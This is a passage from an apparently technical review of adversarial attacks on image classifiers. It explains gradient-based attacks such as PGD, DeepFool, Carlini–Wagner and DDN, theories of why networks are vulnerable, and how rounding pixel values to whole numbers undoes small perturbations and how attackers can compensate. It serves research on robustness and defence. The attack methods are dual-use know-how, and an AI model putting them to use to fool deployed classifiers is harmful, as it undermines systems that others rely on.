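yᵢ₊₁ = clip(yᵢ + α·sign(∇J(yᵢ))).

The clipping moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. Zhang and colleagues treat this iterated method and projected gradient descent, or PGD, as the same attack. The second name describes the general recipe: take a gradient step, then project the result onto the nearest permitted image. When the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the step becomes

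yᵢ₊₁ = proj(yᵢ + α·∇J(yᵢ)/‖∇J(yᵢ)‖),

where the projection shortens the perturbation to ε if it has become longer. Biggio and colleagues' attack on support-vector machines also moved the input back to the edge of a permitted region.

Repeated steps work much better than a single step when the attacker wants a particular class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested both methods on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with randomly chosen target classes. The single-step attack reached the target in 2% of attempts, with an average budget of about 16 grey levels. The iterated attack reached it in 99% of attempts, with an average budget of less than 3 grey levels.

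### Attacks that seek the smallest distortion

**DeepFool** estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the classifier as linear around the current image and step to where the linear version has its boundary:

yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ − g(yᵢ)·∇g(yᵢ)/‖∇g(yᵢ)‖².

The attack uses the linearised step from the two-feature support-vector example. With many classes, it estimates the distance to each other class's boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between those scores' gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats the process until the decision changes, usually within three steps. The steps tend to converge on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

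On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's. This comparison favours DeepFool because it measures Euclidean length, while the sign method limits the largest change to any pixel value. The comparison also uses a single ε for all the images, large enough for the sign method to fool the network on 90% of them. On smaller images, the sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large by Euclidean length, but only about 2 to 3 times as large when both attacks limited the largest change and were compared by that measure.

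**The saliency-map attack**, by Papernot and colleagues, tries to change as few pixels as possible. In Carlini and Wagner's summary, it considers pixels in pairs and computes two sums for each pair (p, q) and target class t:

A = ∂zₜ/∂xₚ + ∂zₜ/∂x_q, and B = the same sum over the logits of all the other classes.

For each pair of pixels, the saliency-map attack estimates how changing them would affect the target class's score (A) and the other classes' combined score (B). It selects the pair with the largest −A·B among those with positive A and negative B. It sets both pixels to an extreme value, 0 or 255, and repeats until the network chooses the target or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap. Searching all pairs in a 299 by 299 colour image takes about 2³⁶ operations per step, so Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet. They designed an alternative that first allows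 every pixel to change, then rules out the least useful ones. On CIFAR-10, their attack changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the saliency-map attack.

**The Carlini–Wagner attack** for Euclidean distortion combines the two aims in one quantity. In its untargeted form, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·max(g(x + δ), −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second lowers the score. Once the score reaches −κ, the second term stops falling and only the first has an effect, pulling the image back towards the original. The solution therefore settles at a margin of κ, which is the boundary when κ = 0. A larger κ makes the network more confident in the wrong class. A targeted attack replaces g with the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit.

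To keep pixel values in range without clipping, Carlini and Wagner write each one, on the 0-to-1 scale, as (tanh u + 1)/2 and optimise u, which can be any real number. The attack fails if the constant c is too small and does little to limit distortion if c is too large, so they search for the smallest value that works on each image, running up to 10,000 steps per value.

Carlini and Wagner's use of logits also defeated a defence called defensive distillation. This training method raised the average size of the logits in one of their networks from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities became so extreme that gradients of the loss rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and several earlier attacks stopped making progress. Carlini and Wagner's attacks differentiate the logits instead, and they succeeded on every image.

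**Decoupled direction and norm**, or DDN, avoids the search for c. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, let the gradient determine only the perturbation's direction and set its length by a separate rule:

1. Add a step of length α along the gradient of J to the current perturbation.
2. If the current image already fools the network, reduce the permitted length ρ by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
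3. Rescale the perturbation to length ρ, and return any pixels outside the valid range to its limits.

The attack repeats these steps and keeps the shortest perturbation that worked. Near the best direction, the image alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply the perturbation's length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, a change of only 0.25%, so the search can adjust the length more finely than a single 5% step allows.

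Rony and colleagues compared three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. The table gives each attack's mean distortion over successful attempts only, converted to root-mean-square grey levels.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean distortion | Median distortion | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 21,309 |
| DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 41 |
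| DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1,000 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours for the whole set, while DDN with 100 steps took less than 10 minutes. DeepFool had the lowest median, but DDN rounded its images to whole grey levels at every step. Rony and colleagues mention this restriction only for DDN, their own attack. The ranking also depends on who runs the attacks. Carlini and Wagner, using the same network design, reported the opposite order, with 0.16 grey levels for their attack and 0.45 for DeepFool.

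If the classifier's score were linear, a random perturbation would typically need to be 518 times as long as DDN's to reach the decision boundary. A perturbation of that size, about 92 grey levels, would hide most of the photograph.

Zhang and colleagues see DDN's repeated crossing of the boundary as wasted effort. Their attack, boundary projection, first crosses the boundary quickly, then moves at right angles to the gradient, which keeps the loss roughly constant while the perturbation gets shorter.

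### Where each attack leaves the image

The attacks differ in how much margin remains when they stop, and later processing has to overcome this margin to restore the correct decision.

| Attack | Aim | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Fixed budget | Anywhere, since one step can fall short of the boundary or go far past it |
| Iterated sign method, PGD | Fixed budget | Often at the edge of the budget, and far past the boundary if the budget is generous |
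| DeepFool | Smallest distortion | Just past the boundary, after a 2% extension |
| Saliency map | Fewest changed pixels | Past the boundary by an amount that depends on the last pair of pixels |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest distortion for a chosen margin | Close to the margin κ |
| DDN | Smallest distortion | Just past the boundary |

Suppose an image has a linear score of 4 and lies 0.2 grey levels from the decision boundary, measured as root-mean-square distortion. DeepFool stops at 0.204 grey levels with a score of −0.08. Carlini–Wagner with κ = 4 uses 0.4 grey levels and reaches −4. PGD with a Euclidean budget equivalent to 1 grey level reaches −16. If saving the file then raises each score by 1, DeepFool's image is classified correctly again at 0.92, while the other two are still misclassified at −3 and −15. DeepFool therefore ranks best if the attacks are compared by distortion, but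 PGD ranks best if they are compared by how well they survive saving. Rerunning PGD to find the smallest budget that works would remove its advantage, because that budget also leaves the image near the boundary.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, so the small effects of changing each pixel can add up. They attributed this linearity partly to designers choosing components that are easy to train, such as the ReLU. Researchers had first suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

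Several results support this view. One linear step is often enough to fool a network. Truly linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and an attack raised the error rate of one that distinguished 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the attack direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong decision held over a wide range of step sizes. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets. It also helps explain why they transfer between networks, since two networks with similar gradients should fail on similar perturbations. Carlini and Wagner likewise found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly between an original image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

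A more exact test contradicts the strict form of the linearity claim. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. In the two-pixel network above, the gradient is (2, 7) while x₁ is larger than x₂, but changes to (3, 6) when x₂ becomes larger and the second unit switches off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method for finding every such change along a line. The lines from original images to their fast gradient sign versions crossed many pieces, generally more than lines in a random direction. The gradient along the way differed from the one at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had fewer pieces, which is hard to explain if too much linearity is what makes networks vulnerable.

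These findings are compatible with the near-straight logits, because the change in a score along a line depends only on the gradient's component along that line. The rest of the gradient can vary widely without affecting it. The weaker claim, that many small effects add up along the attack direction, therefore still holds.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on what the classifier has learned to measure, so the dimension argument, which only compares directions, does not explain why the boundary is so close. For a linear classifier that only checks whether an image's average brightness is above 128 grey levels, a step along the gradient is still 518 times as effective as a random one. But to change the decision on an image with an average of 160, an attacker has to darken the pixels by 32 grey levels on average, which anyone would notice.

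### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks learn real patterns that are too faint for people to notice. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

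E[y·f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose photographs of cats tended to contain a faint texture with an amplitude of half a grey level. A classifier would gain accuracy by measuring it, and an attacker could reverse it with a perturbation of one grey level. Many forensic traces are non-robust in this way.

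To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They perturbed each image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

With randomly chosen new labels, the network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations may have added a little visible evidence for the new class, which could have contributed to this result. A second version gave each class one fixed wrong label, so visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for normal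 images.

Under this theory, attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images and found that those with higher accuracy on normal images were more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. The basic result holds up, but its interpretation is less settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns that look like noise are useful in the same sense as ordinary image features. If they were, it should be possible to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other causes, and cite adversarial examples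 by Nakkiran that do not exploit useful features.

A newer proposal attributes vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature affects others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) could control the robustness of small artificial models by changing the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they showed only the reverse effect, that training it to resist attacks reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

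This proposal may complement the feature theory rather than replace it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### Recent results, and quirks of individual networks

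Ordinary training still leaves networks highly vulnerable. Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD. The table compares its accuracy under attack with that of a version trained on attacked images.

| Largest permitted change | Ordinary training | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 1 grey level | 66.5% | – |
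| 3 grey levels | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8 grey levels | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16 grey levels | 0.7% | 14.2% |

An untargeted attack could do more damage, because it can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. These results come from very small photographs and provide little evidence about how large vision models would fare.

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the successful perturbations exploited real patterns in the data or quirks of a single network. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how much each attacked image changed the copies' average output. A perturbation that exploits a real pattern should affect the copies too. They compared each change with the typical difference between normal images of the two classes involved.

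At a budget of 1 grey level, 51.4% of the successful perturbations produced less than a twentieth of that difference. The share fell to 32.3% at 3 grey levels and 0.1% at 8. The smallest perturbations therefore often exploit weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones mostly change features that other copies share. Protecting a network against one kind of perturbation does not ensure protection against the other. A training method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights removed most of the weaknesses specific to one network and raised accuracy at 1 grey level to 79.1%, but accuracy at 3 grey levels was still only 7.5%.

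Perturbations that exploit quirks also appear fragile. Crawford and colleagues made some by rewarding the attack for leaving the other copies' decisions unchanged. They then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which the network had seen in training. About 86% of these images returned to their correct class, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD images with a budget of 16 grey levels kept the attacker's class.

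## Why rounding to whole pixel values erases small perturbations

Saving an attacked image as an ordinary file changes it far less than the flips, crops and colour changes that Crawford and colleagues applied. Rounding moves no pixel value by more than half a grey level, which nobody would notice, yet it can undo an attack completely. The argument for why this happens has four premises:

1. To fool a classifier in service, the attacker has to deliver an image file.
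2. The pixel values in that file are whole numbers.
3. Attacks with low distortion change most pixel values by less than half a grey level, so rounding returns those values to the original.
4. Attacks that minimise distortion stop just past the decision boundary, so they fail if they lose even a little of their effect.

When all four hold, rounding often restores the original decision. Each premise has exceptions, though, and the exceptions determine which attacks survive.

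### The attacker has to deliver a file

Most attack programs never produce an image file. They feed an array of real numbers directly into the network and record whether the network misclassifies it. Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 papers on such attacks from two 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that the attacks in 22 of them (88%) produced arrays that were not valid images. Two of the other three papers attacked cameras with printed stickers or patterns on a screen, and the third introduced DDN, which can round pixel values at every step. Many of the 22 papers still showed pictures of their attacked images, but preparing those pictures for publication rounded their pixel values, so the published versions may not fool the network.

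An attacker who controls the software between the image file and the network, for example on their own device, can avoid rounding. In their report on an attack-and-defence competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, the organisers described an attacker who can choose the exact 32-bit real numbers that enter the model. They suggested that a real attacker might do this by uploading a PNG file designed to be misread. Bonnet and colleagues reply that an attacker with so much control would have no reason to keep the values between 0 and 1, as these attacks do. They also regard a misread file as a flaw that programmers should fix in the image-decoding software. They point out that a defender could block most published attacks simply by checking whether the incoming values correspond to whole pixel values.

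One objection is that many classifiers first resize an image to a fixed size, which mixes neighbouring pixels and produces fractions, so the network does receive values between whole numbers. Bonnet and colleagues reply that resizing happens inside the classifier, after the attacker has submitted the image.

Resizing can still give an attacker finer control, but only if the attacker plans for whole-number pixel values. Suppose the classifier halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, and keeps the fractions. Raising one pixel in a block by one grey level then raises the corresponding input to the network by 0.25. But the four pixels have equal derivatives, so an ordinary gradient attack would produce the same increase by raising each of them by 0.25, and rounding the pixel values would remove all four changes.

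### The file stores whole numbers

Some image formats allow more than 256 levels per pixel value. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for preserving attacks when images are saved, lists the common formats and their bit depths. The table converts these depths to grey levels, assuming that each format's full range corresponds to 0 to 255.

| Bits per value | Typical formats | Step, in grey levels | Largest rounding error |
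|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | JPEG, PNG, BMP | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | Raw camera files | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 14 | Raw camera files | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 16 | PNG, TIFF | 0.004 | 0.002 |

TIFF and OpenEXR, a format for scenes with extreme contrast, can store pixel values as floating-point numbers. An attacker who can submit a 16-bit PNG loses almost none of the perturbation to rounding, as long as the classifier reads all 16 bits.

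How often rounding erases a perturbation depends on which image formats the classifier accepts. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that formats for real numbers are not widely used, so an attacker usually has to round, which may make the classifier's prediction correct again. Zhu and colleagues also find that whole-number formats predominate in machine learning, and attribute this to the resources that computation and training require. A service can also convert every upload to 8 bits before classifying it, which rounds the pixel values whatever the original format.

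### Most changes are smaller than half a grey level

Zhang and colleagues ran their ImageNet comparison twice, once requiring whole-number pixel values and once allowing any real values. The table gives the mean distortion over successful attacks, converted to root-mean-square grey levels, and the share of images on which each attack fooled the classifier within a distortion limit of 0.49 grey levels. All four attacks computed 100 gradients per image, far fewer than Carlini–Wagner normally uses.

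| Attack | Mean distortion, real values | Mean distortion, whole numbers | Fooled within 0.49, real values | Fooled within 0.49, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean | 0.55 | 0.91 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.84 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 0.14 | 0.21 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 0.08 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |

DDN and boundary projection kept most of their success rate because they round during the attack and can correct for the effect at the next step. The outputs of the other two attacks were rounded only at the end, and their success rate within the limit fell to zero.

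The size of the distortion before rounding limits how many pixel values can remain changed afterward. If a share p of the values changed by half a grey level or more, the mean squared error would be at least p × 0.5², or p/4. For an image with DDN's average distortion of 0.14, p is therefore at most about 8%, and for boundary projection's 0.08 it is under 3%. Rounding would return all the other values to the original. Forensic attacks can be similarly small. In one study of transfer between detectors, the weaker setting changed pixels by at most about 0.27 grey levels on average.

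### Rounding error is not random noise

Let x be an original pixel value, u the change that the attack makes and R the operation of rounding to the nearest whole number. Since x is already a whole number, Bonnet and colleagues write

R(x + u) = x + R(u).

The rounding error is R(u) − u. When u is between −0.5 and 0.5, R(u) is zero, so the error is −u, which cancels the perturbation. For example, if an attack changes a pixel from 120 to 120.3 or 119.8, rounding changes it back to 120.

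Random errors of similar size would do almost no harm to the attack. In the earlier example, the image has 268,203 values and every derivative has a size of 0.0001 per grey level, so shifting every value by 0.2 against the gradient lowers the score by about 5.4. Independent errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 would typically change the score by 0.015. Actual rounding raises the score by the full 5.4 because every rounding error cancels the shift made by the attack.

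The perturbation is lost partly because the software rounds each value to the nearest whole number. If it instead rounded at random, turning 120.2 into 121 with a probability of 0.2 and into 120 otherwise, about a fifth of the values in the example would move by a whole grey level. The score would still fall by about 5.4, give or take 0.02, but the root-mean-square distortion would be 0.45 instead of 0.2. An attacker with the gradient can do better than random rounding by choosing which values to round up, as Bonnet and colleagues' quantiser does. Tondi's attack takes whole-number steps from the start.

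Rounding to whole pixel values erases any change smaller than half a grey level, because each original value sits in the middle of its rounding interval. Coarser quantisation doesn't always erase changes this small, because the original values can lie anywhere in its larger intervals. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) describes the error from coarser quantisation as noise whose pattern depends on the local pixel values, and adds random noise before quantising to weaken this dependence.

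The effect also depends on the rounding rule. Zhu and colleagues mention programs that drop the digits after the decimal point instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. This turns 120.2 into 120 and 119.8 into 119, so it erases every small increase and enlarges every small decrease to a full grey level. If half of the derivatives in the example are positive, the score falls by about 13 instead of 5.4. Truncation can therefore strengthen a faint attack that ordinary rounding would erase, though it also darkens the image slightly.

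### What happens to the distortion

Bonnet and colleagues also calculated how rounding changes a perturbation's size. Writing q for the rounding error, the squared distortion of one pixel value after rounding is

(u + q)² = u² + q² + 2uq.

If the perturbation is large compared with one grey level, q is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and is uncorrelated with u. The average of q² is then 1/12 and the average of 2uq is zero, so rounding increases the mean squared error by 1/12, or about 0.083. This standard result in signal processing suggests that rounding adds a little harmless noise.

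The standard result is wrong for small perturbations, because q = −u and the three terms become u² + u² − 2u², which is zero. To cover the cases in between, Bonnet and colleagues model the perturbation as a vector of fixed length and random direction. For an image with 268,203 values, rounding reduces the expected mean squared error if it was below about 0.08 before rounding and increases it if it was higher. This threshold corresponds to a root-mean-square distortion of about 0.28 grey levels. When Zhang and colleagues let DDN and boundary projection use real values, both produced distortions well below it.

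The fast gradient sign method is a special case because it changes every value by the same amount, ε. If ε is below 0.5, rounding removes the whole perturbation. If ε is between 0.5 and 1, rounding turns every change into a full grey level, so a perturbation of 0.6 grows by two-thirds.

### How much of the score change survives

The size of the rounded perturbation does not directly show whether the attack still works, because the few surviving changes may be the most effective ones. A linear classifier with weights w allows an exact calculation. Suppose that the attacker moves in the direction opposite to w, so that u = −cw for a constant c > 0, and that the entries of u follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of σ grey levels.

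The change to each pixel value lowers the score by an amount proportional to u² before rounding and to u·R(u) afterwards. The share of the score change that remains after rounding is therefore the average of u·R(u) divided by σ².

The size of R(u) is the number of thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on that the size of u exceeds. For a Gaussian variable, the average of u when it lies above a threshold a, counting all other cases as zero, is σφ(a/σ), where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). Negative values contribute the same amount again. Adding up the thresholds and dividing by σ² gives

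share kept = (2/σ) Σ φ((k − ½)/σ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

At σ = 0.2, for example, the first term is 10 × φ(2.5), or about 0.18, and the others are negligible.

| σ before rounding | Values still changed | Distortion after rounding | Share of score change kept | Farthest boundary still crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.0008 | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.035 |
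| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

These figures are calculated under the stated assumptions, not measured on a real network. The last column is σ multiplied by the share kept, in root-mean-square grey levels. The rounded image can cross the decision boundary only if the boundary lies within this distance of the original image.

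The share of the effect that survives rounding rises steeply with σ, from almost nothing at σ = 0.1 to two-thirds at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.1, a change must be five standard deviations from zero to survive, so an image with 268,203 values would usually have no surviving changes. At σ = 0.2, changes survive in only 1.2% of the values, but these changes preserve 18% of the effect because they belong to the pixels with the largest weights and rounding enlarges most of these changes to a full grey level.

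An attacker can therefore overcome rounding by scaling up the perturbation. If the boundary is 0.16 grey levels away, a real-valued attack needs a distortion of 0.16. The same perturbation must be scaled to about 0.28 to survive rounding, which is roughly three-quarters larger but still far too faint to see.

Real perturbations need not be Gaussian. More of the effect survives rounding at the same σ if a few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest. If all the derivatives are the same size, none of it survives when σ is below 0.5, as with the sign method. A network's gradient also changes with the image, so the linear calculation only roughly estimates where rounding starts to matter.

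### Attacks that stop at the boundary

An attack can still succeed after rounding if its margin covers the lost part of the score change. DeepFool extends its perturbation by 2%, so on a linear classifier it must keep at least 1/1.02, or 98%, of its effect. In the table, only the perturbation with σ = 0.5 does. An attack that went twice as far as necessary would need to keep only half and would succeed from σ = 0.3 upwards.

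When a perturbation is large, a very small margin past the decision boundary is enough to survive rounding. Rounding error then behaves like random noise, and in an image with 268,203 values, its component along the gradient is equivalent to a distortion of only about 0.0006 grey levels. DeepFool extends a perturbation of 5 grey levels by 2%, or 0.1 grey levels, which is more than a hundred times as much. But if an attack stops exactly on the boundary, rounding has a roughly even chance of moving the image back to the original class's side.

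Four examples from Bonnet and colleagues fit this account. They attacked photographs with Euclidean PGD and saved the results as PNG files. On an ordinary ResNet-50 network, the rounded images had distortions of 0.23 to 0.33 grey levels, and all four were classified correctly again. On a version trained to resist attacks, the distortions were 7 to 12 grey levels, yet three of the four were classified correctly again. Those perturbations were far too large for rounding to erase, so the attacked images probably lacked margin. However, the examples were chosen for their visible distortion, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

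### Measured failures

Bonnet and colleagues measured the effect of rounding by running the fast gradient sign method against ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with values of ε between 0 and 1. Without rounding, the success rate climbed gradually as the distortion grew. With rounding, it stayed near zero until the distortion was almost 1 grey level, then jumped to nearly 100%. The few successes just below 1 came from images in which some values were already at 0 or 255 and could not move further.

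Without rounding, Carlini–Wagner and PGD needed the least distortion, followed by the iterated sign method and then the single-step version. Rounding defeated all four. The better attacks changed the pixels so little that the changes were too small to store as whole values.

In a broader study, *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) analysed 35 methods for finding adversarial examples and concluded that 29 were exposed to the problem. They then ran 20 publicly available tools, mostly with default settings, and compared success rates before and after converting the real-valued arrays to whole-number images. The table shows ten of the results, all from tests on 100 ImageNet photographs. Query-based attacks need only the network's outputs for submitted images, not its gradient.

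| Attack | Information used | Success, real values | Success, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign method | Gradient | 100% | 100% |
| Saliency map | Gradient | 96% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | Gradient | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | Gradient | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradient | 100% | 10% |
| GenAttack | Queries | 100% | 91% |
| NES-PGD | Queries | 100% | 53% |
| DBA | Queries | 100% | 28% |
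| Bandits | Queries | 94% | 11% |
| ZOO | Queries | 58% | 6% |

L-BFGS is the optimisation attack that Szegedy's group used. Of the 20 tools, 14 lost some of their successes to rounding, and 8 lost more than half. The six that lost none included the iterated sign method, which moves in whole grey levels, and the saliency-map attack, which sets pixels to extreme values. This pattern supports the third premise, but the results do not rank the attacks fairly because, as Bu and colleagues caution, the tools attacked different networks with different settings.

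The problem also affects verification tools, which are meant either to find an adversarial example near an image or to prove that none exists. MIPVerify, one such tool, found adversarial examples for 42% of a set of handwritten digits, but none remained adversarial after conversion to whole pixel values. A network can therefore misclassify a real-valued array near an image without misclassifying any nearby image file.

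One of the tests nearly isolates the effect of stopping at the boundary. Bu and colleagues ran the iterated sign method and a variant with momentum, using both the original programs and the versions in Foolbox, a popular toolkit. Rounding erased none of the original programs' successes but 90% of the Foolbox versions' successes. After an attack, Foolbox by default searches between the original and attacked images for the exact boundary. This search removes the margin and also turns whole-number changes into fractions, so the test does not show how much each contributes.

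Earlier researchers knew about the issue but thought it minor. Carlini and Wagner, who named the discretisation problem, wrote that rounding would slightly degrade an attack. Bu and colleagues trace this judgement to experiments on handwritten digits, where perturbations are much larger than on photographs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a root-mean-square distortion of about 18 grey levels on digits, and rounding barely changed it. On photographs, the same attack needed only 0.67 grey levels. Bu and colleagues also found several reports on GitHub from users of attack software asking why their adversarial images stopped working once saved.

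### Larger perturbations

An attacker can avoid most of these losses by using a larger budget, as researchers now commonly do for other reasons. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression as a defence, gives the usual budgets for the sign method as 4 grey levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. Rounding has little effect on an attack that changes most values by several whole grey levels. Even a budget of one grey level was enough to fool ResNet-18 on almost every photograph in Bonnet and colleagues' test, and people rarely notice a change that small.

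*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), which tests methods for tracing generated images to their source, uses perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. It saves every attacked image as an 8-bit PNG and computes all results from the saved files, so none of the reported successes depends on fractional pixel values that the files could not store.

Allowing a larger perturbation does not always repair an attack designed to minimise distortion. Bu and colleagues tried to improve nine of the affected tools by changing their settings. Enlarging the perturbation helped DBA but not DeepFool, L-BFGS or DeepXplore, a tool for testing networks. Demanding more confidence in the wrong class helped Carlini–Wagner but not ZOO. Fixing the step size helped NES-PGD and DBA. Only three of the nine tools improved, and they needed more distortion or more queries.

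The defender can respond to larger perturbations by rounding more coarsely, but this works less well than the success of ordinary rounding suggests. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces images to a few levels per colour before DINOv2, a large vision model, classifies them. The attack still worked with 20 levels, while two levels erased the picture's content along with the perturbation. Three levels removed the attack's effect and preserved the model's accuracy on normal images.

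A perturbation of a few grey levels survives rounding to twenty evenly spaced levels, even though these are about 13.4 grey levels apart, because the original values are no longer in the middle of their rounding intervals. If they are spread evenly across the intervals, a shift of 4 grey levels carries about 30% of them over an edge, and each of those moves by 13.4, so the average change is still 4. The coarser grid adds noise to the perturbation instead of erasing it. The method also passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, which helps to preserve local averages.

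### Rounding the network instead of the image

Engineers also use the word quantisation for storing a network's weights, or the intermediate values it computes, in fewer bits to save memory and time. This doesn't change the image file. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) describes how it can still cancel an attack, when two slightly different intermediate values fall into the same interval and become equal. The paper gives this as a reason why attacks computed on a network at one precision often fail on a copy at another.

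The protection is unreliable because intermediate values can start close to a rounding boundary. With a step of 1, rounding turns a change of 0.04, from 0.48 to 0.52, into a change of 1, which is 25 times as large. Perturbations also tend to grow as they pass through a network. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) compared the first layer's outputs for normal and attacked images, with and without rounding those outputs to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets of outputs closer together when the attack was small, but moved them further apart when the attack exceeded about 3 grey levels.

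Quantising the network made it less robust. Lin and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with the fast gradient sign method at 8 grey levels. It classified 39.3% of the attacked images correctly at full precision, 30.2% at 5 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed, at 94.8%, 94.7% and 93.9%, so a test without attacks would not have revealed the difference. When they trained the network to keep perturbations from growing between layers, the quantised versions became slightly more robust than the full-precision one.

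*Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), however, reports that ordinary quantised networks lost less accuracy than the full-precision network under PGD with budgets of about 2.6 to 5.1 grey levels, although every version failed under stronger attacks. The study attributes this advantage partly to misaligned gradients. That would mean the attack changed the images in a poor direction, which an attacker with a better estimate of the gradient could correct.

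## Attacks that produce valid whole-number images

Rounding to the nearest whole number often undoes an attack because it is done without regard to the classifier. An attacker who has the classifier can instead choose whole numbers that keep the attack working. The methods range from taking larger steps to calculating, for each pixel value, whether rounding up or down is worth the distortion.

### Too many images to try

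The attacker's problem now has an extra condition on the perturbation e:

minimise ‖e‖ subject to: every entry of e is a whole number, every value of x + e lies between 0 and 255, and the classifier's decision on x + e is wrong.

A common shortcut is to start from a real-valued perturbation u that already works and round each entry either down (⌊u⌋) or up (⌈u⌉). A change of 0.3 can become 0 or 1, and −0.3 can become −1 or 0. With n pixel values, this leaves 2ⁿ possible images. For n = 268,203, 2ⁿ has more than 80,000 digits, so trying every image is impossible. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) allows d choices per value instead of two, which gives dⁿ images. With d = 4, for example, a change of 0.3 can become −1, 0, 1 or 2.

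If the classifier's score were linear, the problem would be easy, because each whole-number change would add a fixed amount of squared distortion and have a fixed effect on the score. The attacker could rank the changes by effect per unit of squared distortion and apply them in that order until the decision changed. The total squared distortion would exceed the minimum by at most the amount added by one change. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels, so the ranking is only approximate and the attacker has to check the result on the network itself.

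### Whole-number steps

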